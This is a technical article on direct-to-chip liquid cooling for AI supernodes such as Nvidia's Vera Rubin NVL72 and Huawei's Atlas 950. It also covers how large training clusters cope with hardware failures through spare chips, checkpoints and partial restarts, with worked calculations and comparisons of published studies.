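Heat leaves the chip through a cold plate, a metal plate with fine liquid channels that sits on the chip's package. How hot the chip gets depends on its power and on the thermal resistance between it and the coolant:

chip temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance

If a Rubin GPU drawing 2,300 watts has to stay below 85 °C with coolant at 45 °C, the thermal resistance between the chip and the coolant can be at most 40 ÷ 2,300 = 0.017 °C per watt. Narrower channels lower the resistance by putting more metal in contact with the liquid, but they need more pressure to move the coolant and are more easily blocked by dirt.

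Coolant also warms as it passes from one chip to the next. In *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026), a study of cold plates for the GB200 board, the coolant flows over the two 1,200-watt GPUs before the 300-watt CPU because GPUs usually tolerate a smaller temperature rise.

A manifold, a pair of vertical pipes in the rack, delivers coolant to each tray and carries it away. Its couplings close when unplugged, so a technician can remove a tray without draining the rack. Dividing the flow evenly is difficult because more coolant flows where there is less resistance, so a partly blocked tray gets less. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) recommends flow sensors and control valves on the branch to each rack.

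The coolant then returns to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. The exchanger passes the heat to the building's water loop without mixing the two liquids, which keeps dirt in the building's pipes away from the cold plates. Supermicro ships Vera Rubin racks with distribution units that can remove up to 1.8 megawatts of heat, according to ServerNews, enough for eight of these racks at full power.

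Outside the building, a dry cooler blows air over radiator coils, so it can only cool the water to a few degrees above the outdoor temperature. A cooling tower evaporates water, so it can reach lower temperatures, especially in dry air. A chiller uses refrigeration and works in any weather, but it uses far more electricity than the other two.

Each transfer needs a temperature difference, and the differences add up. *A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME* (2020) gives measurements for the computer of a Canadian radio telescope, in which coolant passes through four GPUs one after another:

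| Step | Temperature difference (°C) |
|---|---|
| Outdoor air to building loop | up to 3 |
| Building loop to rack loop | 8.7 |
| Rack loop to first GPU | 8.7 |
| Rack loop to fourth GPU | 19.2 |

In racks that drew only 7 kilowatts each, the first GPU ran about 20 °C above the outdoor air and the fourth about 31 °C above it. These temperature differences grow in proportion to power unless designers add flow or heat-exchange surface, so a 220-kilowatt rack needs much better cold plates and heat exchangers.

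### Denser racks, fewer fans and steadier clocks

Liquid cooling saves space because a cold plate is much flatter than the finned heat sink that an air-cooled chip needs. Above about 700 watts per GPU, according to Schneider Electric's *Optimizing AI Infrastructure* (2026), the heat sink makes the server taller, so fewer servers fit in a rack and the links between GPUs get longer.

For a supernode, the most important benefit of liquid cooling is that it lets the GPUs sit close enough together for short copper links. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* claims that full liquid cooling shrank a system from six rack slots to two. If the 18 compute trays in a Vera Rubin rack were three times as tall, they alone would need 54 slots, more than the rack has. The GPUs would spread over at least two racks, and many would be too far apart for short copper links.

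The other two benefits are lower fan power and steadier clock speeds. A chip slows its clock when it gets too hot, so a cooler chip can stay closer to its maximum speed. A cold plate does not add arithmetic units or raise the chip's rated peak, so at the same clock speed the chip performs the same number of operations with either kind of cooling. The cooler chip does use slightly less power, because leakage current, which flows through transistors even when they are switched off, increases with temperature.

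*Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) measured these effects on two servers with eight H100 GPUs each. One had cold plates on its GPUs and CPUs and four fans for the remaining parts. The other was air-cooled, with eight fans and no cold plates. Both used the same 20 °C water supply, which cooled the air-cooled server through a heat exchanger in the rack's rear door.

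The team ran a two-hour stress test, fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 32 billion weights and trained three video models:

| Measurement | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled |
|---|---|---|
| GPU temperature, stress test | 54–72 °C | 41–50 °C |
| Trillion operations a second per GPU, stress test | 46 | 54 |
| Server power, stress test | 8.16 kW | 6.99 kW |
| Average server power, eight training jobs | 6.2 kW | 5.2 kW |

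The liquid-cooled GPUs were 17% faster in the stress test, but in real training throughput rose by an average of only 0.3%, while server power fell by about a sixth. The study attributes the stress-test speedup to higher clock rates on the cooler chips, but the team didn't record those rates. The test also used double-precision arithmetic, which AI training rarely needs.

The eight GPUs together used an average of 148 watts less in the training jobs, or about 4%. The whole server used 980 watts less, so most of the saving came from outside the GPUs, and the fans are the most likely source. Pumping coolant through such a server would take less than 40 watts, by the estimate at the start of this section.

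The servers also had different CPUs. The liquid-cooled server's CPUs had the higher power rating, so they don't explain its lower power use, but they may have affected its speed. The largest reductions in training time, 3% and 5%, came with two video models that kept the GPUs only about 60% busy, where cooling should matter least. The team ran each job once and advises caution with differences below 1%. The first author works for Johnson Controls, which sells cooling equipment.

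Other tests also favour liquid cooling. Latif and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Ramakrishnan and colleagues in which liquid cooling raised GPU throughput by 2.7% and cut power by 12%. In older tests of whole data centres, Nvidia and Equinix each found that liquid-cooled facilities did the same work with about 30% less energy. Nobody can repeat the comparison on an NVL72 rack, because Nvidia sells these racks only with liquid cooling.

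Fans also distort power usage effectiveness (PUE), the usual measure of a data centre's efficiency. PUE is the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy the computers use, and the computers' share includes the fans inside each server. Suppose the air-cooled server, which draws 6.2 kilowatts, needs another 1.24 kilowatts for cooling and other overhead. The PUE is then 1.2. If liquid cooling cuts the server's power to 5.2 kilowatts and the overhead stays the same, PUE rises to 1.24, even though total power falls by 13%.

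### Warm coolant instead of chillers

A chiller typically uses 1 kilowatt of electricity to remove 5 or 6 kilowatts of heat, so it adds 24 to 29 kilowatts to the demand of a 145-kilowatt rack. An operator can leave the chiller off whenever the rack can run on coolant warm enough to lose its heat directly to the outdoor air. If the dry cooler and the coolant distribution unit each need a temperature difference of 5 °C, coolant at 45 °C works in outdoor air of up to 35 °C, while coolant at 25 °C works only up to 15 °C.

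ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, classifies facilities by the maximum temperature of the cooling water they supply. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) treats ASHRAE's class W17 (up to 17 °C) as typical of conventional chilled water and W45 (up to 45 °C) as typical of warm-water designs.

Nvidia says Rubin racks can take in coolant at up to 45 °C and release it at about 55 °C. The coolant is three-quarters water and one-quarter propylene glycol, which absorbs slightly less heat per litre than pure water. With a 10 °C rise, a 220-kilowatt rack would need about 335 litres of coolant a minute. An Nvidia cooling director expects dry coolers to be enough except for perhaps 1% of the year in some climates.

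That is too optimistic for the hottest places. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) modelled cooling in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. For every zone to do without chillers at least 99.5% of the time, the coolant had to be at 49 °C with dry coolers, but only 33 °C with evaporative cooling. Abu Dhabi was the only city that needed a degree more in each case. With dry coolers, 45 °C coolant met the 99.5% threshold on 77% of the world's land, and 40 °C coolant met it on 71%.

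In the model, liquid cooling used 25 to 56% less cooling energy than air cooling at typical temperatures of 30 °C for the coolant and 25 °C for the air. When both systems ran warm enough to avoid chillers, liquid cooling still saved 22 to 39%. Operators of air-cooled rooms could get part of the benefit by running them warmer, if their servers can tolerate it.

Warmer coolant raises the chips' power use, because warmer chips leak more current. Zhang and colleagues found that, with evaporative cooling, servers and cooling together used the least energy with coolant at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. PUE kept falling above these temperatures because the extra power from leakage counts as computer use. The researchers based the result on measurements of an existing GPU server, and note that nobody outside Nvidia knows whether Rubin's power use stays constant at 45 °C.

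Warm water may also slow the chips down. The H100s in *Cooling Matters* ran at 41 to 50 °C with water at 20 °C. With the same cold plates and water at 45 °C, they would reach about 66 to 75 °C, slightly hotter than the air-cooled ones. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) warns that warm water can make some chips lower their clock rates, and that the resulting delays in synchronised jobs often cancel the energy saved on cooling. NVIDIA says Rubin keeps its full performance with water at 45 °C, which would require better cold plates or chips that tolerate more heat. An operator can avoid this risk by running the coolant colder whenever the outdoor air is cool enough.

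NVIDIA says conventional cooling towers consume 2.6 million gallons of water per megawatt a year, or about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. This is well within the range of 0.38 to 2.63 litres that Zhang and colleagues calculated for evaporative systems, depending on climate and coolant temperature. At NVIDIA's rate, cooling a 145-kilowatt rack would evaporate about 3,900 litres a day, whereas dry coolers would use almost no water.

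Operators can set a hybrid cooler to spray water only on warmer days. In the model, starting the spray at an outdoor temperature of 20 °C instead of 1 °C cut the median water use by 70%. These figures exclude the water that power stations use to produce the electricity.

### Boiling coolants and immersion

Nvidia's racks use single-phase cold plates, in which the coolant stays liquid. In a two-phase system, the coolant boils on the hot surface of the cold plate, and a condenser turns the vapour back into liquid. A kilogram of a typical refrigerant absorbs about 150 kilojoules as it boils, at a nearly constant temperature, while a kilogram of water absorbs 42 kilojoules as it warms by 10 °C. A two-phase system can therefore pump much less liquid, and the last chip in a row gets coolant at about the same temperature as the first.

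But the pipes have to handle vapour under pressure, and refrigerants cost more than water and glycol. Boiling can also remove heat only up to a certain rate. If a chip produces heat faster than bubbles can leave its surface, a layer of vapour insulates the chip and its temperature jumps.

Immersion cooling puts the whole server in a tank of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. In some systems the liquid boils. It reaches every component, so the server needs no fans or cold plates. However, the usual oils hold less than half as much heat per litre as water, and some seals, cables and optical parts are incompatible with them. *Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators* (2025), a study of particle accelerators and the computing they need, points to such compatibility problems and notes that immersion cannot use standard racks.

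According to Latif and colleagues, Zhu and Wang showed in *Energy-efficient LLM Training in GPU datacenters with Immersion Cooling Systems* that chips cooled by boiling liquid can still slow down if the liquid doesn't remove heat as fast as they produce it.

Immersion suits supernodes poorly because builders need to pack the trays upright around a central set of links, and technicians have to lift hardware out of a tank and let it drip before repairing it. Single-phase cold plates fit into ordinary racks and still have room to improve. If a Rubin GPU's two dies are as large as Blackwell's, its 2,300 watts are spread over about 16 square centimetres, or roughly 140 watts per square centimetre. Zhang and colleagues cite a laboratory design with microscopic channels that removed up to 3,000 watts per square centimetre with liquid water.

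### Nvidia's liquid-cooled rack and Huawei's two versions

Nvidia needs liquid cooling more than Huawei does because its chips and racks produce more heat. Huawei put its Ascend 950 supernodes on sale in September 2026, in a liquid-cooled version, the Atlas 950, and an air-cooled one, the Atlas 850E. The figures for Huawei's machines come from the company, as reported by 云鹏 (2026), in *打破“算力存储通信”三堵墙，昇腾超节点给出十万亿大模型训推“最优解”*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西:

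| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Atlas 950 | Atlas 850E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 1,024 | 32 to 768 |
| Power per accelerator | up to 2,300 watts | 950 watts per module | Not given |
| Accelerator heat per cabinet | 166 kilowatts | 61 kilowatts | Depends on the room |
| Cooling | Liquid for all parts, no fans | Liquid, including the optical modules | Air, with phase-change heat spreaders |

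Each cold plate in the Atlas 950 can remove 2,000 watts, enough for two NPU modules. Huawei also cools the machine's 4,000 or so optical modules with liquid, which should help the lasers last longer. Huawei claims this saves as much electricity as several thousand households use, which is hard to believe because the modules, at 30 watts each, would draw 120 kilowatts in total, about as much as a few hundred Chinese households.

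The Atlas 850E uses what Huawei calls phase-change cooling. Such devices usually contain a little sealed liquid that boils beside the chip and condenses on a wide set of fins, spreading the heat over more metal before fans blow it away. If the 850E uses the same 950-watt modules, eight of them produce 7.6 kilowatts, less than the 8.16 kilowatts that the whole air-cooled H100 server drew in the stress test. Air cooling seems able to handle that much heat. Nvidia also sells air-cooled servers with eight GPUs, but no air-cooled supernode.

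The maximum of 768 NPUs is far above the 96 in earlier descriptions of the 850E, so a buyer should check which size Huawei delivers. Huawei also claims 2.5 times the per-chip throughput of other air-cooled clusters, without naming them.

The air-cooled version suits a company that wants to run models on up to a few hundred chips in a building it already has. Iceotope's *Extending 45°C Cooling Beyond NVIDIA’s Rubin AI Factories* notes that most older sites have no coolant distribution units, dry coolers or suitable water supply. The observation is sound, although Iceotope sells a solution to this problem.

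The energy saving alone would rarely pay for converting a small site. If liquid cooling saves 1 kilowatt per eight chips, as in *Cooling Matters*, a machine with 96 chips saves 12 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $10,500 a year, which is little compared with the price of new pipes, pumps and outdoor coolers. For 10,000 chips, the saving is about $1.1 million a year, and the cost of the outdoor equipment and engineering is spread over many more racks.

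Space also matters more as the machine grows. In a room that can cool 30 kilowatts per cabinet, 96 NPUs need about four cabinets, or about 24 NPUs per cabinet, while an Atlas 950 cabinet holds 64. More cabinets take up more floor space and need longer links. An operator building a new site for thousands of chips, or with little grid power to spare, therefore has good reasons to choose liquid cooling.

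### When the cooling fails

Liquid cooling adds pipes, joints and pumps that can fail. In DatacenterDynamics' *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*, a manager at the data-centre company NTT says liquid cooling is more complicated than air cooling and has more ways to fail.

Water with glycol conducts electricity, so even a small leak can short-circuit a board. A leak shows up as a drop in pressure or coolant level, and moisture sensors can help locate it. According to Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026), the system may shut equipment down, depending on the leak's location and severity.

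If a blockage halves the flow through a tray that still produces the same heat, the coolant warms by 20 °C instead of 10. *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026), a proposal for monitoring software, treats such an increase as a possible sign of a clogged manifold, and a sudden drop in a rack's power as a possible sign of pump failure. By the time the power drops, the chips have probably slowed down to avoid overheating, so a flow sensor should give an earlier warning.

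Other faults take weeks or months to appear. StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* describes a technical bulletin from May 2026 that covers the most common ones:

- Welding and grinding damage the thin oxide layer that protects stainless steel. If nobody restores it, iron gets into the coolant and clogs the cold plates. One untreated part can endanger the whole system.
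- Air trapped in the pipes weakens cooling, damages pumps and speeds up corrosion. Coolant releases dissolved air best when it is hot, so the problem may appear only once the racks have run at full load for a while.
- A wrong mixture of water and glycol changes how easily the coolant flows and how much heat it carries. Even filling the pipes under vacuum, a popular way to keep air out, can partly separate the mixture, so operators should test a sample afterwards.
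- Filling, flushing or connecting equipment can raise the pressure beyond what the servers can withstand.

Pump failure is the most urgent fault. According to ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a request for research proposals from late 2025, liquid-cooled servers slow down about 30 seconds after losing coolant flow. Air-cooled servers heat up over 5 to 10 minutes. But the 30-second figure comes from servers rated at up to 160 watts, and ASHRAE knew of no published data on how fast the coolant can safely warm up with high-power chips.

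A rough calculation suggests that a modern chip reaches its temperature limit within a few seconds if coolant flow stops. Suppose a 2,300-watt GPU has a cold plate containing half a kilogram of copper and 50 grams of coolant. Warming both by 1 °C takes about 390 joules, so without flow they warm by about 6 °C per second. If the chip normally runs 20 °C below its limit, it reaches that limit in three to four seconds. Scaling ASHRAE's 30-second figure by power gives about two seconds.

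Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* gives an even shorter time, less than a second. Vertiv sells backup power, but the claim is possible for the hottest parts of a die, because still liquid carries heat away from the metal poorly. Pumps take a moment to stop, however, which lengthens the time. The GPU usually survives by slowing down or switching off, which interrupts its job. Vertiv warns that nearby memory, power regulators and storage may not have such protection.

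If a chiller or dry cooler fails but the pumps keep running, operators have much more time to respond. A cubic metre of water in the pipes absorbs 42 megajoules as it warms by 10 °C, which is nearly five minutes of heat from a 145-kilowatt rack. Engineers sometimes add a small storage tank to extend this time, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), but the tank only helps while the pumps are running.

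Pumps therefore need uninterrupted backup power, but ASHRAE notes that data centres typically don't connect their cooling equipment to it. ASHRAE also cites studies showing that a complete loss of pumping is much worse than a partial one. This is a reason to run two pumps together at reduced speed rather than keep one switched off as a spare, because some coolant keeps flowing if either fails.

ASHRAE's 2024 guidance, reported in DatacenterDynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*, also advises operators to plan for moving work to other machines before the servers slow down. A large training job can't move with only a few seconds of warning, so it depends on the spare pumps or on progress it has already saved.

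## Joining supernodes and coping with failures

The largest training runs need far more chips than one supernode holds, so operators join many supernodes over the slower scale-out network. The slower network is adequate because the heaviest traffic stays inside the supernodes. Failures are harder to deal with, because in a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, some part breaks every few hours, and one broken part can stop all the others.

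### What the scale-out network carries

During training, the scale-out network carries the corrections to the weights, called gradients, and any data that passes between pipeline stages in different supernodes.

Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, simulated a training run that allows an estimate of both. A model with 480 billion weights trains on about 32,800 Nvidia B200s. Each copy fills eight scale-up domains of 32 chips, which makes 256 chips per copy and 128 copies. Each chip therefore holds 1.875 billion weights, and their gradients take up 3.75 gigabytes at two bytes each. In a ring exchange, each chip sends nearly twice this amount, once to add up the gradients and once to pass round the totals:

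2 × 127/128 × 3.75 = 7.4 gigabytes

At 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second per chip, the exchange takes 74 milliseconds. A step covers 16 million tokens and requires about 1.4 quadrillion operations per chip, which take 1.4 seconds at 1 PFLOPS. The exchange would add about 5% to the step time even if software could not overlap it with computing.

The same run shows why tensor parallelism has to stay inside the domain. These estimates use the model's 100 layers and 20,480 numbers per token:

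| Traffic | Sent by each chip per step | Time at 100 gigabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 500 gigabytes | 5 seconds |
| Gradient exchange | 7.4 gigabytes | 74 milliseconds |
| Pipeline transfers | 0.3 gigabytes | 3 milliseconds |

NVLink, at 900 gigabytes a second, cuts the 5 seconds to about 0.55.

Gradients can even travel between buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network that joins several data-centre buildings. Delays between buildings are 30 times as long as within a rack, and if all chips send at once, each gets only about 36% of its normal bandwidth. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model within one building and sends only gradients between buildings. At that reduced bandwidth, the exchange in the example would take 208 milliseconds, still much less than the computing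 time.

Overlapping the exchange with computing takes care. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes training on GB300 NVL72 racks joined by 400-gigabit links for each GPU. One routine calculation occupied so many of the GPU's cores that the communication software had to wait. Replacing it with a version that left some cores free shortened each training step by 10%.

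When a model answers users, the scale-out network may also carry the key-value cache, the stored results that let a model continue from a prompt without processing it again. Huawei Cloud processes some prompts on older Ascend 910B servers outside the supernode and generates the answers inside it, so the cache has to move between them. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes up about 70 kilobytes per token. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* reports an average prompt of 13,000 tokens for one production workload, so the cache for such a prompt would be 0.9 gigabytes. Moving it over a 400-gigabit link takes 18 milliseconds and happens once per request, compared with the roughly 900 milliseconds users wait for the first token.

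### How often large groups fail

The usual baseline is Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, which suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. That is one interruption for every

16,384 × 54 ÷ 419 = 2,110 GPU-days

where a GPU-day is one GPU running for one day. A single GPU would therefore cause an interruption about once in six years. If failures are independent and equally likely for every chip, dividing 2,110 by the number of chips gives the average time between interruptions for a group of any size.

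In Meta's record, faulty GPUs and their HBM caused 220 of the 419 interruptions, while network switches and cables caused only 35. A supernode would have had most of the same failures, though 陶 presents the record as showing the limit of clusters built from ordinary servers, which supernodes are meant to overcome.

Patel and Nishball (2025) reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that, as of August 2025, nobody had completed a large training run on NVL72 racks. The copper NVLink connections were still unreliable after long factory tests, and the tools for diagnosing them were poor. By late 2026, Reflection had trained Beam on 6,144 GB300s in NVL72 racks. The run needed 103 recoveries in 20.2 days, or one per 1,205 GPU-days.

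| Chips | Time between interruptions, Llama 3.1 rate | Time between interruptions, Beam rate |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 29 days | 17 days |
| 384 | 5.5 days | 3.1 days |
| 1,024 | 2.1 days | 1.2 days |
| 8,192 | 6.2 hours | 3.5 hours |

Beam's rate is 1.75 times as high, but this doesn't prove that the racks are less reliable than eight-chip servers. NVSwitch failures caused most of the NVLink faults, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* also lists expired login credentials, power failures that took the whole fleet offline, and a software bug that made jobs hang when a network card failed.

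Rates vary just as much within one company. On a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, that is one per 3,500 GPU-days, a lower rate than in Llama 3.1's training. But they also give a figure of one failure every 18 minutes for about 98,000 GPUs, or one per 1,200 GPU-days. The times in the table could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

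Ascend supernodes seem to have no comparable public record, although many are in use. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* describes network glitches and HBM faults as frequent but doesn't give rates. Huawei has also published estimates of network failures and an availability figure, but neither is a log of a working machine.

### Why one failure idles many chips

In ordinary training, every chip needs results from others before it can continue. If one chip stops, its tensor-parallel group cannot finish the current layer. The other pipeline stages then run out of data and the other copies of the model wait for gradients, so the whole cluster is idle within seconds.

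The job can restart without the broken chip, but the chip may leave a gap for days. Arfeen and colleagues assume three to five days to replace failed hardware. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovery in systems that serve models, cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5% of hardware failed each month and that many repairs needed the vendor. At the Llama 3.1 rate, with hardware causing 78% of interruptions and repairs taking three days, the share of chips out of service at any time is

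0.78 ÷ 2,110 × 3 = 0.11%

This small share is more likely to leave a larger group incomplete. If a fraction *f* of chips is out of service at random, the chance that a group of *n* chips is complete is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 0.1% out, 99% of eight-chip groups are complete, but only 94% of 64-chip groups, which matches the figure Arfeen and colleagues give. The chance is 68% for 384 chips and 36% for 1,024, and a group of 8,192 would almost never be complete. A supernode of that size is therefore only practical if its software can work around missing chips.

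Serving a mixture-of-experts model has the same weakness, because every layer exchanges tokens among all the chips that hold experts. Huawei's engineers warn that a fault in one device can take down the whole system.

### Spare chips and saved progress

The simplest remedy is to keep spare chips in each domain. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors*, Nvidia recommends running a job on 64 of an NVL72's 72 GPUs and keeping eight as spares. Reflection did this with Beam, using 16 of each rack's 18 compute trays. The other two ran less important work until the main job needed them.

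If 0.1% of chips are out of service at random, about 7% of racks have at least one broken GPU. But only about one rack in 20,000 has three broken trays, which would leave too few working GPUs for the job. The main job gives up 11% of the rack's GPUs, a loss partly offset by the lower-priority work they do. Using 64 chips also makes it easier to divide a model evenly.

Because spares don't preserve the work in progress, operators also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the rest of the training state. After a failure, they restart from the latest one. If failures happen at random times, each one loses on average half the work done between two checkpoints. Saving more often reduces this loss, but older methods stop the chips during each save. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, cites estimates that such checkpoints take up 12 to 43% of training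 time.

Beam's software saves in the background instead:

1. Between two training steps, it lists the data to save and starts copying it from the GPUs to ordinary server memory.
2. The GPUs begin the next step while the copying continues. They wait only if it is unfinished when they are ready to change the weights, since that would mix old and new values.
3. A separate program writes the copy to storage. It can finish even if the training job crashes in the meantime.

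Each checkpoint was 7.7 terabytes, or 1.25 gigabytes per GPU if spread evenly, and the software saved one every 250 steps.

Even so, failures lost the run a lot of time. It took 21.9 days, of which 77% went into steps that contributed to the final model. Of the five days lost, 1.7 went to other uses of the cluster. The median restart took 9.7 minutes, which comes to 0.7 days over 103 recoveries. The remaining 2.6 days, or about 37 minutes per recovery, must have gone mostly to repeated work and to restarts slower than the median.

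The GPUs also needed a median of 34 minutes after a restart to return to 90% of their normal speed. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it had fully recovered. This lowered the average speed by about a seventh, so the run did roughly two-thirds of the work the same GPUs could have done without interruptions.

Fixes to fault detection, alerts and checkpoint timing raised the productive share to 92.3% over the last 3.4 days. The period is short, but the improvement suggests that many of the early losses came from immature software and procedures.

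### Restarting only part of the system

At Meta's largest scale, restarting everything after each failure became impractical. Salpekar and colleagues found that a full restart at about 98,000 GPUs took 10 minutes, even with spare machines ready. This is partly because connections between GPUs take longer to set up in larger clusters, at 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000. With a failure every 18 minutes, restarts leave only 8 minutes of each 18 for productive work, or 44%.

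Meta's alternative restarts only the copy of the model that contains the fault, while the others keep training. The returning copy fetches the current weights from healthy GPUs during a step and contributes a gradient of zero. At the end of the step, it receives the same combined gradient as the others, so it finishes with the same weights. This cut the pause to 3 minutes and raised productive time to 80%. Each step uses less data while a copy is missing, which could affect the model's quality. Meta found no significant effect but tested this on only 256 GPUs.

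Huawei Cloud made a similar change in how it serves models. At first, any failure restarted a whole group of machines. Later, the software could restart prompt processing and text generation separately, and it could continue generating text on fewer chips as long as at least one copy of every expert remained. It now handles many faults without a restart. After a network glitch, all chips go back one step and compute the token again. If part of a chip's HBM fails, the software stops using that part, and only requests that had data there may fail.

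### Retrying and rerouting on the links

Many link faults last only an instant, so the hardware can often correct them before software detects them. In link-level retry, the sender attaches a check code to each block of data and keeps a copy of the block. If the code doesn't match on arrival, the receiver requests the block again. Resending takes microseconds, and without it a lost block could hang the job.

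If a link stays down, the system needs another path. Every GPU in an NVL72 connects to all 18 switch chips, so its traffic can avoid a broken one. Semiconductor Engineering claims this works "without performance compromise", because 64 GPUs need only 16 of the switches. But each GPU loses one of its 18 links, or nearly 6% of its bandwidth, which would slow any exchange that uses all 18.

In scale-out networks, Alibaba connects each server to two switches so that one broken switch cannot cut it off. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 0.057% of the links between Alibaba's network cards and switches fail each month. At that rate, a cluster with 100,000 such links would have a link failure about every 13 hours. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites an estimate of less than half an hour, which assumes that links last five years on average. Alibaba's failure rate implies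 an average of nearly 150 years.

### Why optical links add faults

Optical links fail more often than copper cables because lasers wear out and connectors get dirty. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of Chinese language models, lists optical modules and HBM among the main hardware causes of interrupted training.

Huawei's engineers estimated the effect in *UB-Mesh* (2025), the paper that proposes its layout with more direct links and fewer switches. The estimates are for about 8,000 NPUs:

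| | Conventional switched network | UB-Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Optical cable failures a year | 574 | 1.55 |
| Electrical cable failures a year | 13.8 | 5.82 |
| Switch failures a year | 45 | 81.6 |
| Time between network failures | 13.8 hours | 98.5 hours |
| Availability with 75-minute repairs | 91.6% | 98.8% |

At the Llama 3.1 rate, a group of 8,192 chips would have about 1,400 interruptions a year. Another 574 from optical links would shorten the average time between interruptions from 6.2 hours to 4.4, unless the hardware could keep some of these faults from causing interruptions.

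The failure estimate for UB-Mesh looks too favourable. The paper says that the layout removes 93% of the optical modules, which should leave about 40 optical failures a year, not the 1.55 it estimates. The time between network failures would then be about 69 hours, still five times as long as in the switched network, so the case for using copper where it reaches doesn't depend on the 1.55 estimate.

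The supernodes Huawei sells still need thousands of optical links, and Xu acknowledged in 2025 that existing optical cables were not reliable enough for them. He said Huawei had redesigned its optical parts and built protection into every layer of UnifiedBus. The hardware detects a fault and switches to another optical path within about 100 nanoseconds. An Ascend 950 sending at 1 terabyte a second transmits only 100 kilobytes in that time, which is little enough to buffer and resend. Xu claimed these measures made optical links 100 times more reliable, but gave no failure counts.

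For its data-centre networks, Huawei also sells modules that detect dirty or loose fibre connections. Huawei says they resolve faults in under a minute and reduce interruptions from network faults by 90% during inference.

In its most recent claim, reported by TechNode, Huawei says its near-packaged optics raise the availability of the Ascend 960 supernode, due in 2027, to 99.8%. Using fewer, larger optical units leaves fewer parts to fail, although a fault in one affects more traffic.

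It is unclear what Huawei counts as available. At the Llama 3.1 rate, 4,096 chips would be interrupted every 12.4 hours. To lose only 0.2% of its time, the machine would have to recover from each interruption in 1.5 minutes, far faster than Beam's median of 9.7 minutes. Huawei's figure more likely covers only the network, or counts the system as available while some of its chips are down. *UB-Mesh* gives almost the same figure, 99.78%, for the network alone, assuming that operators find a fault within 10 minutes and move the work within three.

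### Training with chips missing

Without spares, an operator usually has to leave out every tensor-parallel group that contains a broken chip. In the simulation by Arfeen and colleagues, this reduced throughput by up to 12% when 0.4% of the chips were out of service. The formula for complete groups gives the same result, since 1 − 0.996^32 is 12%.

A method called nonuniform tensor parallelism keeps damaged groups in use. If two of a group's 32 chips fail, each layer is split across the other 30. The affected copy of the model then processes seven samples per step instead of eight, so it finishes at the same time as the other copies.

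The gradient exchange is difficult because the damaged copy now divides its weights among 30 chips, while the healthy copies divide theirs among 32. Before the exchange, each healthy group rearranges its gradients over NVLink to fit 30 chips, so that each has exactly one partner in the damaged copy. Afterwards, the group moves the gradients back. Most of this rearranging happens while the chips are still computing.

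The researchers also propose racks that can give the remaining chips up to 30% more power, so that they run faster and keep up with a full set of samples. They compared the three approaches:

| Approach | Largest loss of throughput | Spare 32-chip domains needed to avoid pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out damaged groups | 12% | 90 |
| Nonuniform tensor parallelism | 3% | 16 |
| Same, with extra power | under 1% | 0 |

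Ninety domains contain 2,880 chips, almost 9% of the cluster.

These results come from a simulator. The team's working prototype had only 16 older A100 GPUs, where the rearrangement slowed training by less than 1%. Some models also don't divide evenly among the remaining chips. The simulated model has 128 attention heads, which are parts of a layer that can't be split between chips. With 32 chips, each gets four heads, but with 30, eight chips get five. Those eight do 25% more of this work, although the group has lost only 6% of its chips.

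In this simulation, larger domains deliver more throughput per chip even without the new method. At about 32,000 chips, domains of 32 deliver 28% more than domains of eight. With 0.4% of chips out of service, excluding damaged groups reduces throughput by 12% with the larger domains and 3% with the smaller ones, which narrows the advantage to about 16%.

### How failures reduce the gain from more chips

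Suppose each of *n* chips fails at a rate *r*, and every failure stops the whole job for a time *D*, including repeated work. Then

useful share of time = 1 − *n* × *r* × *D*

effective chips = *n* × (1 − *n* × *r* × *D*)

Each added chip does some work but also interrupts all the others a little more often, so the loss grows with the square of *n*. With Meta's rate of one failure every 18 minutes at 98,000 GPUs, the formula gives:

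| GPUs | Time between failures | Effective GPUs, 10-minute stops | Effective GPUs, 3-minute stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,000 | 36 minutes | 35,000 | 45,000 |
| 98,000 | 18 minutes | 44,000 | 82,000 |
| 147,000 | 12 minutes | 25,000 | 110,000 |

With 10-minute stops, output peaks at about 88,000 GPUs and falls as more are added. With 3-minute stops, it peaks at about 294,000. These figures use Meta's method, which assumes that chips keep failing at the same rate during a recovery. If they failed only while working, output would level off instead of falling.

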